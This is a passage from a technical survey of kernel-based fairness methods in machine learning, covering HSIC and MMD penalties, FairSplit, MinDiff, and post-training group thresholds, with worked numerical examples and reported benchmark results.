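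Small groups have little influence on the penalty. With two groups, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in mean scores, where p is one group's share of the population. A gap of 0.30 gives a linear HSIC of 0.0056 when the groups are equal in size, but only 0.0002 when one group is 5% of the population. The same disparity adds about 1/28 as much to the loss in the second case.

Sampling error is also a problem in small batches. The estimate is a sum of squares, so chance differences between groups make it positive on average even when the score is independent of S. An adversary, by contrast, tends to underestimate mutual information.

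### Solving for the weights directly

Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017) used HSIC as a fairness penalty in *Fair Kernel Learning*. They built on an earlier classifier that penalized an approximation of mutual information. That penalty had no direct solution and could handle only one sensitive attribute at a time.

With a linear model, a squared-error loss and a linear kernel on the predictions, the HSIC penalty is a quadratic function of the model's weights. A single formula then gives the best weights:

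w = (XᵀX + γI + (λ/n²) XᵀSSᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

The columns of X and S have their means subtracted, and γ sets the usual penalty on large weights. With λ = 0, this is ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression. The term XᵀS holds the covariances between the inputs and the sensitive attributes, up to a factor of n. As λ grows, the formula shrinks the weight on combinations of inputs that covary with S and leaves the others alone.

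The kernel version of the method replaces the inputs with kernel features, so the model can be nonlinear. It has one weight per training example, and fitting it requires inverting a matrix with one row per example, which takes a lot of computation for large data sets. But each new value of λ requires only another matrix inversion, not another training run that might fail to converge.

Pérez-Suay and colleagues tried 25 values of λ on the Adult census data, first with gender as the sensitive attribute and then with gender and race together. They trained on 5,000 people and averaged over 25 repetitions. In both cases the kernel version reached a low error rate with predictions that were almost independent of the sensitive attributes. It did better when its inputs included those attributes, as the inputs to Zhang and colleagues' model did in their artificial example.

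In a second test, the classifier predicted contraceptive use among 1,473 married women in a 1987 Indonesian survey. The sensitive attributes, taken one at a time, were the wife's education, the husband's education, the number of children and media exposure. Removing the dependence on the sensitive attribute raised the classification error by 2% to 5%.

This direct solution requires a linear kernel on the predictions, so it cannot tell a group in which half score 0.9 and half score 0.1 from a group in which everyone scores 0.5. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) makes this limitation explicit by distinguishing full parity from parity in expectation, which requires only that the average prediction not depend on S. An income model could give men and women the same average prediction but a wider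 spread for one gender, and the top 10% of predicted earners could then all be of the same gender.

With a Gaussian kernel on the predictions, the penalty can detect any difference between the groups' prediction distributions, not just a difference in averages. But the penalty is then no longer quadratic, so the weights can't be solved for directly and need iterative, gradient-based training.

### The Gaussian-process interpretation

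Li and colleagues showed that the penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any labels, it treats some functions as more plausible than others, according to a matrix K_X of kernel values between the training inputs. Adding the HSIC penalty is equivalent to replacing K_X with

(K_X⁻¹ + δHLH)⁻¹

where δ is proportional to λ. Functions whose values covary with S become less plausible from the start.

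The effect is easiest to see in a linear model where each input covaries with at most one feature of S. The penalty changes each coefficient's prior variance from 1 to 1/(1 + δn²c²), where c is the covariance between that input and its feature of S. If δn²c² = 9, the variance falls to 0.1 and the coefficient stays close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger value. If c = 0, the coefficient's variance remains 1.

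Users can choose the kernel's settings by maximizing the probability of the observed data, instead of trying a grid of values and comparing errors on held-out data. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

Li and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the true outcome is independent of S, a continuous attribute. They biased the recorded outcomes by adding a fixed amount when S is positive and subtracting the same amount otherwise. Predicting the true outcome requires combining S with another input. The table gives their results for Gaussian-process models. R² is the share of variance a model explains, and is negative if the model does worse than predicting the average for everyone.

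| Method | Correlation with S | R², recorded outcomes | R², true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| S left out of the inputs | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Inputs made independent of S | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| HSIC penalty, λ = 200 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Making the inputs independent of S removed the useful signal along with the bias. The HSIC penalty applies only to the output, so the penalized model could still use S to predict the true outcome. This model fitted the recorded outcomes less well than the ordinary model but predicted the true outcomes better.

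The example was designed to favour this approach, since removing dependence on S corrects the labels. The settings also mattered. With the same penalty weight but settings chosen by cross-validation, kernel ridge regression had an R² of 0.32 on the true outcomes, slightly below the 0.33 it reached without a penalty.

In a test on real data, a model predicted violent crime rates in 1,993 American communities, with several continuous measures of racial composition and of income by race as sensitive attributes. The penalty reduced measured dependence on these attributes from 0.050 to 0.0024 but raised the typical prediction error from 0.63 to 0.77.

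### Normalized HSIC

The value of HSIC depends on the units of its inputs. If group A were coded as S = 0.1 instead of S = 1, the linear HSIC would fall by a factor of 100 even though no score changed. Li and colleagues point out that if the settings of the kernel on S can vary during training, the model can lower its penalty by changing the kernel without becoming fairer.

The remedy is to divide the covariances by the variation in the variables, much as correlation does. Normalizing for both the score and S gives a measure called NOCCO, but the weights then no longer have a direct solution. Li and colleagues therefore normalize for S alone, which keeps the direct solution. If the kernel on S is flexible enough, their penalty equals the variance in the scores that S can explain, regardless of the kernel's settings.

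For the eight applicants, the squared covariance is 0.0056 and the variance of S is 0.25, so the penalty is 0.0056/0.25 = 0.0225. The total variance of the scores is 0.075, so group membership explains 30% of it. This version of the penalty also shrinks less when one group is small. For a given gap in mean scores, it is about 5 times smaller when one group makes up 5% of the data than when the groups are equal in size, while the squared covariance alone is about 28 times smaller.

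In a simulation with 700 training examples and 50 repetitions, the normalized penalty gave a better trade-off between error and dependence than plain HSIC. The advantage held when Li and colleagues measured dependence by mutual information, which neither method had minimized. Their normalized penalty still covers only average scores, so it too provides parity in expectation.

### Penalties for equalized odds

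The penalties described so far target demographic parity. Equalized odds requires penalizing dependence conditional on the true label Y, which both *Fair Kernel Learning* and Li and colleagues left for later work. When Y is categorical, one can add up separate penalties for each label, whatever the choice of D, but each penalty is then estimated from a smaller sample. Women with high incomes are under 4% of the Adult test data, so a batch of 128 people drawn in those proportions would contain about five of them.

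A conditional version of the cross-covariance operator avoids splitting the data and also works when Y is continuous. It subtracts the part of the covariance that the true label accounts for:

C(f, S | Y) = C(f, S) − C(f, Y) C(Y, Y)⁻¹ C(Y, S)

With linear kernels and yes-or-no variables, these are ordinary covariances. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.75 and 0.25, and in both groups scores average 0.6 higher for people with Y = 1. The groups' mean scores differ by 0.30, and C(f, S) is 0.075, as it was for the eight applicants. Since C(f, Y) is 0.15, C(Y, Y) is 0.25 and C(Y, S) is 0.125, the conditional covariance is 0.075 − 0.15 × 0.125/0.25 = 0. A demographic-parity penalty would therefore be positive for these scores, but the conditional penalty would be zero.

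This subtraction averages over the labels, so a gap that favours A among people with Y = 1 can cancel one that favours B among people with Y = 0. Measuring the score's dependence on the pair (S, Y), instead of on S alone, prevents this cancellation.

### FairSplit

*FairSplit* applies HSIC to part of a neural network's internal representation. A mask assigns each number in the representation Z either to a Fair Space, which the output layer uses, or to a Sensitive Space, which it ignores. The training loss includes

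ρ_f HSIC(Fair Space, S) − ρ_s HSIC(Sensitive Space, S)

where ρ_f and ρ_s are penalty weights. The first term removes group information from the Fair Space, and the second keeps it in the Sensitive Space. Shkabrii and colleagues argue that it is easier to move group information somewhere else than to suppress it.

The mask is also learned. For each dimension of Z, the method measures the variation among people with the same true label, V_y, and among people in the same group, V_s. It computes V_s/(V_y + V_s), smooths this value over training steps, and puts the dimension in the Fair Space if the result is above one half. For example, a dimension with V_y = 2 and V_s = 6 gets 0.75 and goes into the Fair Space, because it follows the label more closely than the group. An additional loss term reduces the variation within labels in the Fair Space and within groups in the Sensitive Space.

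Shkabrii and colleagues added these components one at a time in experiments on the celebrity photographs. The task is to predict the "attractive" label, and the sensitive attribute is gender. Average precision measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

| Version | Parity gap (points) | Average precision | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 84.5 | 512 |
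| HSIC on the whole representation | 26.6 | 80.7 | 512 |
| With the mask | 22.2 | 80.1 | 391 |
| With the mask and Sensitive Space losses | 18.3 | 80.4 | 334 |

The HSIC penalty on the Fair Space accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, the gap averaged 51.7 points and varied widely between runs.

The method worked better with missing group labels than with wrong ones. The gap rose to 28.0 points when 30% of the labels were missing, but flipping 30% of them at random removed the benefit. Flipping that many labels multiplies the covariance between any feature and the recorded group by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and HSIC by 0.16, so the penalty is much weaker at the same weight, which helps explain the lost benefit.

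### A bound on the parity gap

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the groups' average outputs can be. The outputs here are logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. For a network with C output classes and d dimensions in the Fair Space,

gap in mean logits ≤ c × B × √(C × d) × √HSIC(Fair Space, S)

where B is the largest absolute weight in the output layer, c is a constant that depends on the groups' shares of the population, and HSIC uses linear kernels.

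The proof first shows that the gap is at most c times the square root of the HSIC between the logits and S. With two groups, the two are equal. If the eight applicants' scores were logits, c would be 2.83 and the HSIC 0.0113, and 2.83 × √0.0113 = 0.30, the true gap in means. The proof then uses the fact that a linear output layer multiplies covariances by its weights, so the HSIC of the logits can be large only if the Fair Space covaries with S or the weights are large. B√(C × d) is an upper limit on the overall size of the weights.

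The constant c is at most √2 divided by the smallest group's share. That limit is 2.83 for two equal groups and 28.3 when the smallest group makes up 5% of the population. A small group contributes little to HSIC, so HSIC can be low even when the gap for that group's members is large. But when the researchers cut one gender to 5% of the training photographs, the method still reduced the parity gap from 54.0 to 18.2 points.

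On trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the actual gap in logits for the Adult data, 2.4 times for the celebrity photographs, and 14.3 times for COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants in which the smallest of four groups had a 5% share. The factor √d comes from assuming that every weight could be as large as B, so it doesn't show that a smaller representation is fairer. Size alone made little difference to ordinary classifiers on the Adult data, whose parity gap was 19.8 points with 32 dimensions and 17.5 with 512.

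The bound also does not cover decisions. Two groups can have the same mean logit but different acceptance rates, as when half of one group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in the other scores 0.5. *FairSplit* trains with a Gaussian kernel, which can detect such differences, but the theorem covers neither these differences nor equalized odds.

Finally, the proof requires a linear output layer. Most standard image classifiers have one, and the layers before it can be arbitrarily complex. The guarantee does not hold for a nonlinear output network, which can use group information that linear covariances don't capture. The method still helped in that setting, but less. On the celebrity photographs, it reduced the gap from 53.7 to 23.1 points. On a task that sorts faces into three age bands, with three racial groups, the gap fell from 30.4 to 17.5 points with a nonlinear output network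 and from 27.9 to 12.6 with a linear one.

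## The case for matching score distributions with MMD

Demographic parity holds at every threshold exactly when scores have the same distribution in groups A and B. MMD measures the distance between those two distributions, so an MMD penalty directly targets the difference that violates parity. It needs no second network and no kernel on the sensitive attribute, and the penalty for a given gap between the distributions is the same however small one of the groups is. As with the other penalties, comparing only people with Y = 1 targets equal opportunity, and comparing only people with Y = 0 targets equal false positive rates.

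### Three averages of pairwise similarities

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, for example whether gene data from two laboratories can be analysed together. Averaging each of the kernel's features over group A gives a list μ_A, and averaging over group B gives μ_B. MMD is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

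MMD = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖

Squaring this and multiplying out leaves an expression that contains only kernel values:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

The first average covers all pairs within A, the second all pairs within B, and the third all pairs with one person from each group. MMD² is small when people resemble members of the other group about as much as members of their own.

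For the eight loan applicants, a linear kernel gives average kernel values of 0.4225 within A, 0.1225 within B and 0.2275 between the groups. MMD² is therefore 0.4225 + 0.1225 − 2 × 0.2275 = 0.09, and MMD is 0.30. This MMD equals the gap in mean scores because the linear kernel's only feature is the score itself. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.4 gives averages of 0.768, 0.768 and 0.635, and an MMD² of about 0.27.

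These averages pair each person with themselves as well as with others, which inflates the estimate in small batches. Leaving out the self-pairs gives an estimate that is correct on average. This lowers the estimate from 0.09 to 0.055 with the linear kernel, and from 0.27 to 0.11 with the Gaussian. The corrected estimate can be negative when the groups are very similar.

### An adversary whose best answer has a formula

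MMD can also be defined through a contest like the one in adversarial debiasing. Let f be a function that assigns a number to every score. MMD is the largest difference in averages that any permitted f can achieve:

MMD = max over f of (average of f in A − average of f in B)

MMD permits only functions f that are weighted sums of the kernel's features, with squared weights that add up to at most 1. With a Gaussian kernel, this limit keeps f smooth. The adversary's rating in Madras and colleagues' work has the same form, with f equal to 1 for a guess of "A" and 0 for a guess of "B". MMD replaces these abrupt guesses with smooth functions.

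In return for that restriction, the best f needs no training. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function, and up to a scaling factor it is

f\*(t) = average k(a, t) − average k(b, t)

The MMD witness function is high at scores close to the scores of many members of A, and low at scores close to those of many members of B. A network adversary has to be retrained whenever the classifier changes, whereas the formula for the witness function gives the best response to the current scores at every step.

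Suppose again that half of one group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. With a bandwidth of 0.4, the unscaled witness function is −0.04 at both 0.9 and 0.1, and −0.39 at 0.5, so MMD², the difference between these values, is 0.35. Gradient descent on the penalty moves the first group's scores towards values where the witness function is lower, so the scores of 0.9 fall and those of 0.1 rise.

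MMD, like HSIC, is restricted to smooth functions, so it is insensitive to small differences. This is a drawback for representations. If everyone in A scored 0.51 and everyone in B scored 0.50, a network adversary could separate the groups perfectly, but MMD² would be only 0.0006.

### Thresholds and utilities

In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn place MMD in a family of distances that differ only in which functions f they allow. If f must be a step function, equal to 0 up to some threshold and 1 above it, the distance is the largest parity gap at any threshold, which is 0.50 for the eight applicants. If f can be any function with a slope of at most 1, the distance is the average gap over all thresholds, which is 0.30. Both distances, like MMD with a characteristic kernel, are zero exactly when a model has perfect parity, but the three can rank imperfect models differently.

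A function f can also represent the benefit a person receives from a score, such as a salary that depends on it. The distance is then at most ε exactly when the groups' average benefits differ by at most ε for every permitted f.

For scores between 0 and 1, MMD² with the kernel k(a, b) = min(a, b) equals the squared parity gap averaged over all thresholds. This kernel has one feature for each threshold t, which is 1 if the score exceeds t and 0 otherwise, so the feature's average in a group is the group's acceptance rate at t. For the eight applicants, MMD² is 0.125.

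Rychener and colleagues trained small neural networks with a penalty proportional to this quantity, using batch estimates whose gradients are correct on average. They summarized each trade-off curve by the area under it, with larger areas being better. On the Adult census data, their method had an area of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for a logistic regression with fairness constraints and 0.77 for another neural network method. On COMPAS, its area was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 of two competing methods.

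### When MMD and HSIC are the same penalty

With two groups, MMD and HSIC can be the same penalty apart from a constant. Suppose S is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and A's share of the population is p. The average of each score feature over everyone is pμ_A + (1 − p)μ_B. The covariances between the score features and S are therefore

pμ_A − p(pμ_A + (1 − p)μ_B) = p(1 − p)(μ_A − μ_B)

With a linear kernel on S, HSIC is the sum of the squares of these covariances, so

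HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × MMD²

This holds for any kernel on the scores. For the eight applicants, p is one half and HSIC is 0.09/16 = 0.0056, the value found earlier. *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018) derives an equivalent formula that compares one group with the whole population. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) proves that the two measures are proportional for finite samples.

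Penalizing MMD² with a weight of 1 is therefore the same as penalizing HSIC with a weight of 16 when the groups are equal in size, or about 443 when one group is 5% of the population. If one method beats the other in a test with two groups, the difference must come from the kernels, the estimators, the normalization or the penalty weights, because both methods can in principle detect the same kinds of dependence.

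These details can still matter in practice. Group shares vary between batches, and HSIC gives a gap less weight when a batch has few members of one group. With two members of A in a batch of eight, the factor p²(1 − p)² is 0.035, compared with 0.063 in an evenly split batch. Normalizing HSIC for S changes the factor to p(1 − p). Some methods also penalize MMD instead of its square. With a linear kernel, the gradient of the squared penalty shrinks as the gap in means closes, while that of the unsquared penalty stays the same size.

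The identity changes when there are more than two groups. If each group has its own column of ones and zeros, HSIC becomes a sum over groups of the group's squared share times the MMD² between that group and everyone. An unweighted sum of the MMD² values gives small groups more influence than HSIC does.

A continuous attribute such as age has no groups to compare. In general, HSIC is the squared MMD between the actual pairs of score and attribute and the pairs that would occur if the two were independent (*A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, 2024). Using MMD on the scores alone would require sorting people into age bands, and the penalty would then miss any dependence on age within a band.

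### Targeting a single error rate

Equal false positive rates do not require the groups' full score distributions to match. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, introduced Google's MinDiff method for this purpose. They had in mind systems where a positive decision harms someone, as when a filter flags a comment as abusive. A false positive is then a harmless comment that the filter flags. MinDiff minimizes

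task loss + λ × MMD between the groups' scores among examples with Y = 0

The scores of examples with Y = 1 can differ freely between groups. Only some of the training examples need group labels, and the finished model does not use group labels.

Prost and colleagues compared MMD with an earlier penalty by Beutel and colleagues, which uses the correlation between score and group among examples with Y = 0. That correlation is zero whenever the two groups have the same mean score on those examples, even if their false positive rates differ.

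The first test used the Adult data, a network with one hidden layer, and 20 training runs for each penalty weight. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.5% and the false positive rates of men and women differed by 12 points. The two penalties had similar effects at low weights. At higher weights, the correlation penalty never reduced the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell as low as 65%. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to less than 1 point with accuracy above 83%. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results.

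About 24% of people in this data set have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate and have no gap between groups. The correlation penalty did worst at high weights, where the model trained with it was less accurate than this constant prediction and had a larger gap. This suggests that training went wrong, as well as that correlation is a weak measure.

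Prost and colleagues also used MinDiff in two large production systems. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, which is still a large disparity. Neither penalty noticeably affected performance on the main task.

The other system recommended items to users. The fairness measure was how often the model ranked the clicked item higher in pairs where the user clicked only one. The gap was the difference in this rate between clicked items inside and outside a subgroup. The correlation penalty reduced the gap by 60%, and MMD reduced the remaining gap by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original. Online experiments found no overall loss of performance.

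### Matching internal representations

MMD can also compare a model's internal representations across groups. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a network that compresses the inputs X into a representation Z and then reconstructs X from Z. The reconstruction step also receives S, so Z does not need to contain it. Z can still retain some group information, particularly when S is correlated with the true label, which Z must help predict. An MMD penalty on Z reduces this remaining information.

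To save computation, Louizos and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel's infinite list of features with 500 random cosine functions. They could then average each function within each group and compare the averages, instead of computing the similarity of every pair of people.

They tested the representations with two probes, a logistic regression and a more flexible random forest, which combines many decision trees. In one data set, the task was to predict which of 147,473 patients would go to hospital in the next year, and the sensitive attribute was age. Both probes identified the age group better than chance without the MMD penalty, but only the random forest did with it. These data are a poor test of accuracy, because only 15% of patients went to hospital and every classifier predicted that nobody would.

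On the Adult data, the penalty considerably reduced the gap in predictions. An older method balanced accuracy and fairness better there, but the random forest could recover the sensitive attribute from that method's representation.

A test on photographs of 38 people gave clearer results. The aim was to remove information about the direction of the light, which had five possible values. The random forest's accuracy at identifying the direction fell from 95% to 44%, and the logistic regression's fell from 96% to 57%. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the directions were equally common, so much of the information remained. Accuracy at recognizing the person rose from 78% to 85%, since lighting is irrelevant to identity.

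Louizos and colleagues also compared their method with the adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues. The task was to learn from reviews of one type of product, such as books, and judge whether reviews of another type were positive. The MMD method was more accurate in nine of twelve cases and less than one point behind in the other three.

### Penalizing what a test can detect

The size of MMD² depends on the kernel, which makes it hard to weigh against other parts of the loss. Deka and Sutherland (2022), in *MMD-B-Fair*, instead penalize the power of an MMD test, the probability that it detects a difference between the groups. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the power is approximately

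Φ(√b × MMD² / √V − 1.64)

Here Φ converts a value on the standard normal scale into a probability. The test splits the data into b blocks of people, and V is the variance of the MMD² estimate from one block. If the groups are identical, the power is Φ(−1.64), or 5%. The power rises to 91% if the first term is 3, and to almost 100% if it is 6.

The method also rewards high power to distinguish people with different true labels. Power cannot exceed 100%, so once the difference between labels is obvious, widening it barely improves the objective, and further improvement has to come from reducing the difference between groups. Deka and Sutherland use Gaussian kernels with several bandwidths because training against a single kernel could shift group information to a scale that the kernel would miss.

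One version of the experiment removed the reward for separating labels and penalized MMD²/√V instead of test power. The penalty outweighed the classification loss. The representations were perfectly fair, but predictions from them were no better than chance.

Another test resembled the one by Madras and colleagues on insurance records, again with age as the sensitive attribute. Deka and Sutherland trained representations to predict an index of mortality risk, and then trained new classifiers on them, without any fairness penalty, to predict five groups of medical conditions. Their results have these averages:

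| Representation | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial method of Madras and colleagues | 66.4 | 47.7 |
| Penalty on estimated mutual information | 60.1 | 1.5 |
| Distance based on S-shaped functions | 71.5 | 28.7 |
| MMD-B-Fair, for demographic parity | 69.9 | 21.0 |
| MMD-B-Fair, for equalized odds | 69.5 | 11.0 |

The equalized-odds version had a much smaller gap than the most accurate method and was two points less accurate. The adversarial result may be unreliable because its parity gap is identical for all five conditions, which would be an odd coincidence for five separately trained classifiers.

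On the original prediction tasks, the advantage was less consistent. The equalized-odds version did best on the Adult data, but on an unusual test set where income was independent of gender, despite being strongly related to it in the training data. On COMPAS and the insurance records, both versions did about as well as the distance based on S-shaped functions.

The parity version is easier to use when labels are scarce, because it can learn from one set of people with known outcomes and another with known group membership, even if nobody appears in both. The equalized-odds version needs both labels for the same people.

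### Distance or angle

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, argue that a fairness penalty should use the angle between μ_A and μ_B instead of the distance. Their penalty combines the same three averages as MMD²:

log(average k(a, a′)) + log(average k(b, b′)) − 2 log(average k(a, b))

With the Gaussian kernel, the penalty for the eight applicants is 0.38. With a linear kernel it is zero, because μ_A and μ_B are then single positive numbers and so point in the same direction. The method therefore needs a richer kernel than MMD does to detect even a gap in means.

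Liu and colleagues object that MMD can be large when groups differ in variance or scale, even if their average features point in similar directions. For demographic parity, though, a difference in variance matters, as in the example where one group scores 0.9 or 0.1 and the other scores 0.5. The new penalty is also nonzero in this case, at 0.43.

They also claim a theoretical advantage, but their proof concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, not MMD. It shows that the Cauchy-Schwarz measure never exceeds that divergence when both distributions are normal. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz value, but not the reverse, so the result does not show that the new penalty gives stronger control.

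They argue that HSIC is too sensitive to small changes in a trained model's weights. Their evidence is a plot in which the low-penalty region is somewhat wider for HSIC than for the Cauchy-Schwarz measure.

The experimental results are more favourable. The published version, *Fairness via Independence* (2026), includes these averages over ten runs on the Adult data, with gender as the sensitive attribute:

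| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All three penalties nearly removed the parity gap, but MMD and HSIC doubled the difference in true positive rates, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced it. The table doesn't include false positive rates. Men have the higher base rate in these data, so a useful classifier with equal acceptance rates and equal true positive rates must have a higher false positive rate for women.

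The comparison with MMD also changes both the type of penalty and where it is applied. The MMD penalty acted on the internal representation, whereas the HSIC and Cauchy-Schwarz penalties acted on the predictions. The results therefore do not show how an MMD penalty on the scores would have performed.

### Comparing predictions under interventions

Matching the groups' observed scores removes every difference between them, including differences that an employer may have good reason to use. In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) gives the example of hiring for a physically demanding job, where the employer may legitimately use the results of a strength test. The paper defines fairness in terms of how predictions would be distributed if one could set everyone's gender and nationality to chosen values while holding the test results fixed. The penalty is the MMD between these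 hypothetical distributions for different values of the sensitive attributes.

Estimating the hypothetical distributions from ordinary data requires reweighting. Suppose birthplace influences both nationality and education, and 20 of 100 people born abroad have the local nationality. If each of those 20 gets a weight of 5 and each of the other 80 a weight of 1.25, each nationality group counts as 100 people born abroad. Any remaining difference in predictions between the groups cannot be due to birthplace.

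Which variables to adjust for depends on the causal relations between them, which are usually uncertain. Chikahara groups the variables into clusters, uses the data to infer the possible causal relations between clusters, and finds a set of adjustment variables for each possibility. Training then penalizes the largest MMD across these sets.

Comparing every pair of groups is slow when there are many groups, because the work grows with the square of their number. Chikahara instead compares each group with the average of all the groups, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of groups. The total is the same up to a constant factor. For example, if three groups have mean scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the squared gaps between pairs are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.36, which sum to 0.54. The squared distances from the overall mean of 0.5 are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, which sum to 0.18, a third as much.

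Chikahara tested the method with 20 random seeds and measured accuracy as the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one. On a German credit data set, the penalty reduced unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.762 to 0.760. On the Adult data, unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014 and accuracy from 0.874 to 0.829. Two earlier causal methods reached almost the same unfairness on Adult, 0.015, but with lower accuracy, 0.812 and 0.764.

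These tests measured unfairness with a reweighted MMD, which favours methods that minimize one. The measure also relied on causal graphs from earlier studies, because nobody knows the true causal relations in these data. The method also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two or more of the recorded ones. If that assumption fails, the reweighting may not remove the differences it should, and a low MMD would not guarantee fairness in the causal sense.

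## The case for adjusting thresholds after training instead

The penalties described so far change how a model learns. The alternative is to train the most accurate model possible and then set a separate threshold for each group. For the eight loan applicants, thresholds of 0.65 in group A and 0.35 in group B accept two of the four applicants in each group. This reduces the parity gap to zero without changing any score.

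Adjusting thresholds after training involves no second network to balance and no penalty weight to tune. It works on any model that produces scores, even a purchased one. If the permitted gap changes later, a lender can use the same scores to find new thresholds instead of training a new model. Advocates also claim that when the scores are close to the true probabilities, no training method can do much better.

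### Choosing the thresholds

For demographic parity, the most accurate thresholds have a simple form. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use a rule equivalent to

threshold in A = 1/2 + t / (2p)

threshold in B = 1/2 − t / (2(1 − p))

where p is A's share of the population and t is the smallest shift that brings the gap down to the permitted level. In the example p is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 + t and 0.5 − t, and any shift just above 0.1 closes the gap. If A made up 95% of the population, B's threshold would move 19 times as far as A's, because each changed decision has a larger effect on a small group's acceptance rate.

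For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues set thresholds that accept the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, choosing the share that costs the lender least. Equalized odds is harder because the false positive rates must match too. Moving a group's threshold changes its true and false positive rates together along its ROC curve, and two groups' curves may meet only where the lender accepts everyone or nobody.

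Suppose the threshold in group B accepts 60% of deserving applicants and 20% of undeserving ones. The scores are more informative in group A, where three possible thresholds give these rates:

| Threshold in A | Deserving applicants accepted | Undeserving applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 0% |
| Middle | 75% | 20% |
| Lenient | 80% | 40% |

No single threshold in group A accepts 60% of deserving applicants and 20% of undeserving ones. But the lender can reach those rates by accepting everyone above the strict threshold, rejecting everyone below the lenient one, and flipping a coin for each person in between. This accepts 60% of deserving applicants (the 40% above the strict threshold plus half of the 40% in between) and 20% of undeserving ones (half of the 40% in between).

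The coin flips make decisions in A worse than the middle threshold would, without helping anyone in B. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in having the lender bear this cost, because the lender can reduce it by collecting data that predict better for the worst-predicted group. In their test on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute, a lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

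### Why accurate scores are enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that the best fair classifier needs only each person's group and their true probability of a positive label given all the inputs. Suppose 100 members of group A each have a 70% chance of repaying, and a classifier uses other inputs to choose 40 of them. On average, 28 of those 40 will repay, the same as if the 40 had been chosen at random.

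Doing the same at every probability level in each group produces a rule with the same expected error rates and loss as the elaborate classifier. So if the true probabilities were known, a rule that used only them and the group could match the accuracy and fairness of any model trained with an adversary or a kernel penalty. This argument covers only decisions, because such a rule does not remove group information from a representation that other people will use.

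Real scores only approximate the true probabilities. Within one group and one true label, the share of people above a threshold may differ between the real scores and the true probabilities. The largest such difference, over all thresholds, groups and labels, is d. If the loss from any mistake is at most 1, post-processing the real scores gives an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above that of the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. With d = 0.01, the excess is at most about 0.028. The guarantee weakens as d grows, and even the best fair classifier may not be accurate enough to be useful.

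*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the argument to classifiers that only partly close a gap, and to many fairness measures. It proves that the best trade-offs always come from group-specific thresholds on the true probability, whatever method produced the classifier. The theorem handles one gap at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds.

Some of these optimal rules are hard to defend. For example, a treatment might help sick people and harm healthy ones, while the fairness measure compares the groups' average benefit. Equalizing that benefit with the least loss in overall performance may then mean treating the members of one group who are *least* likely to be sick. In Wilms and Heitz's simulated population, the best trade-offs used such a rule for one group whenever the gap in average benefit was below 0.18.

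### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether adjusting thresholds after training works as well on real data as the theory suggests. Many papers had reported improvements over such post-processing, but Cruz and Hardt identify two errors that confounded the comparisons. First, researchers compared methods at different levels of fairness, typically making post-processing equalize error rates exactly while the competing methods left a gap between groups. Second, they started from different underlying models, so a better predictor could look like a better fairness method.

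To correct the first error, they wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They define the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. Even a small permitted gap can help. In one of their examples, a gap of 0.05 made coin flips unnecessary.

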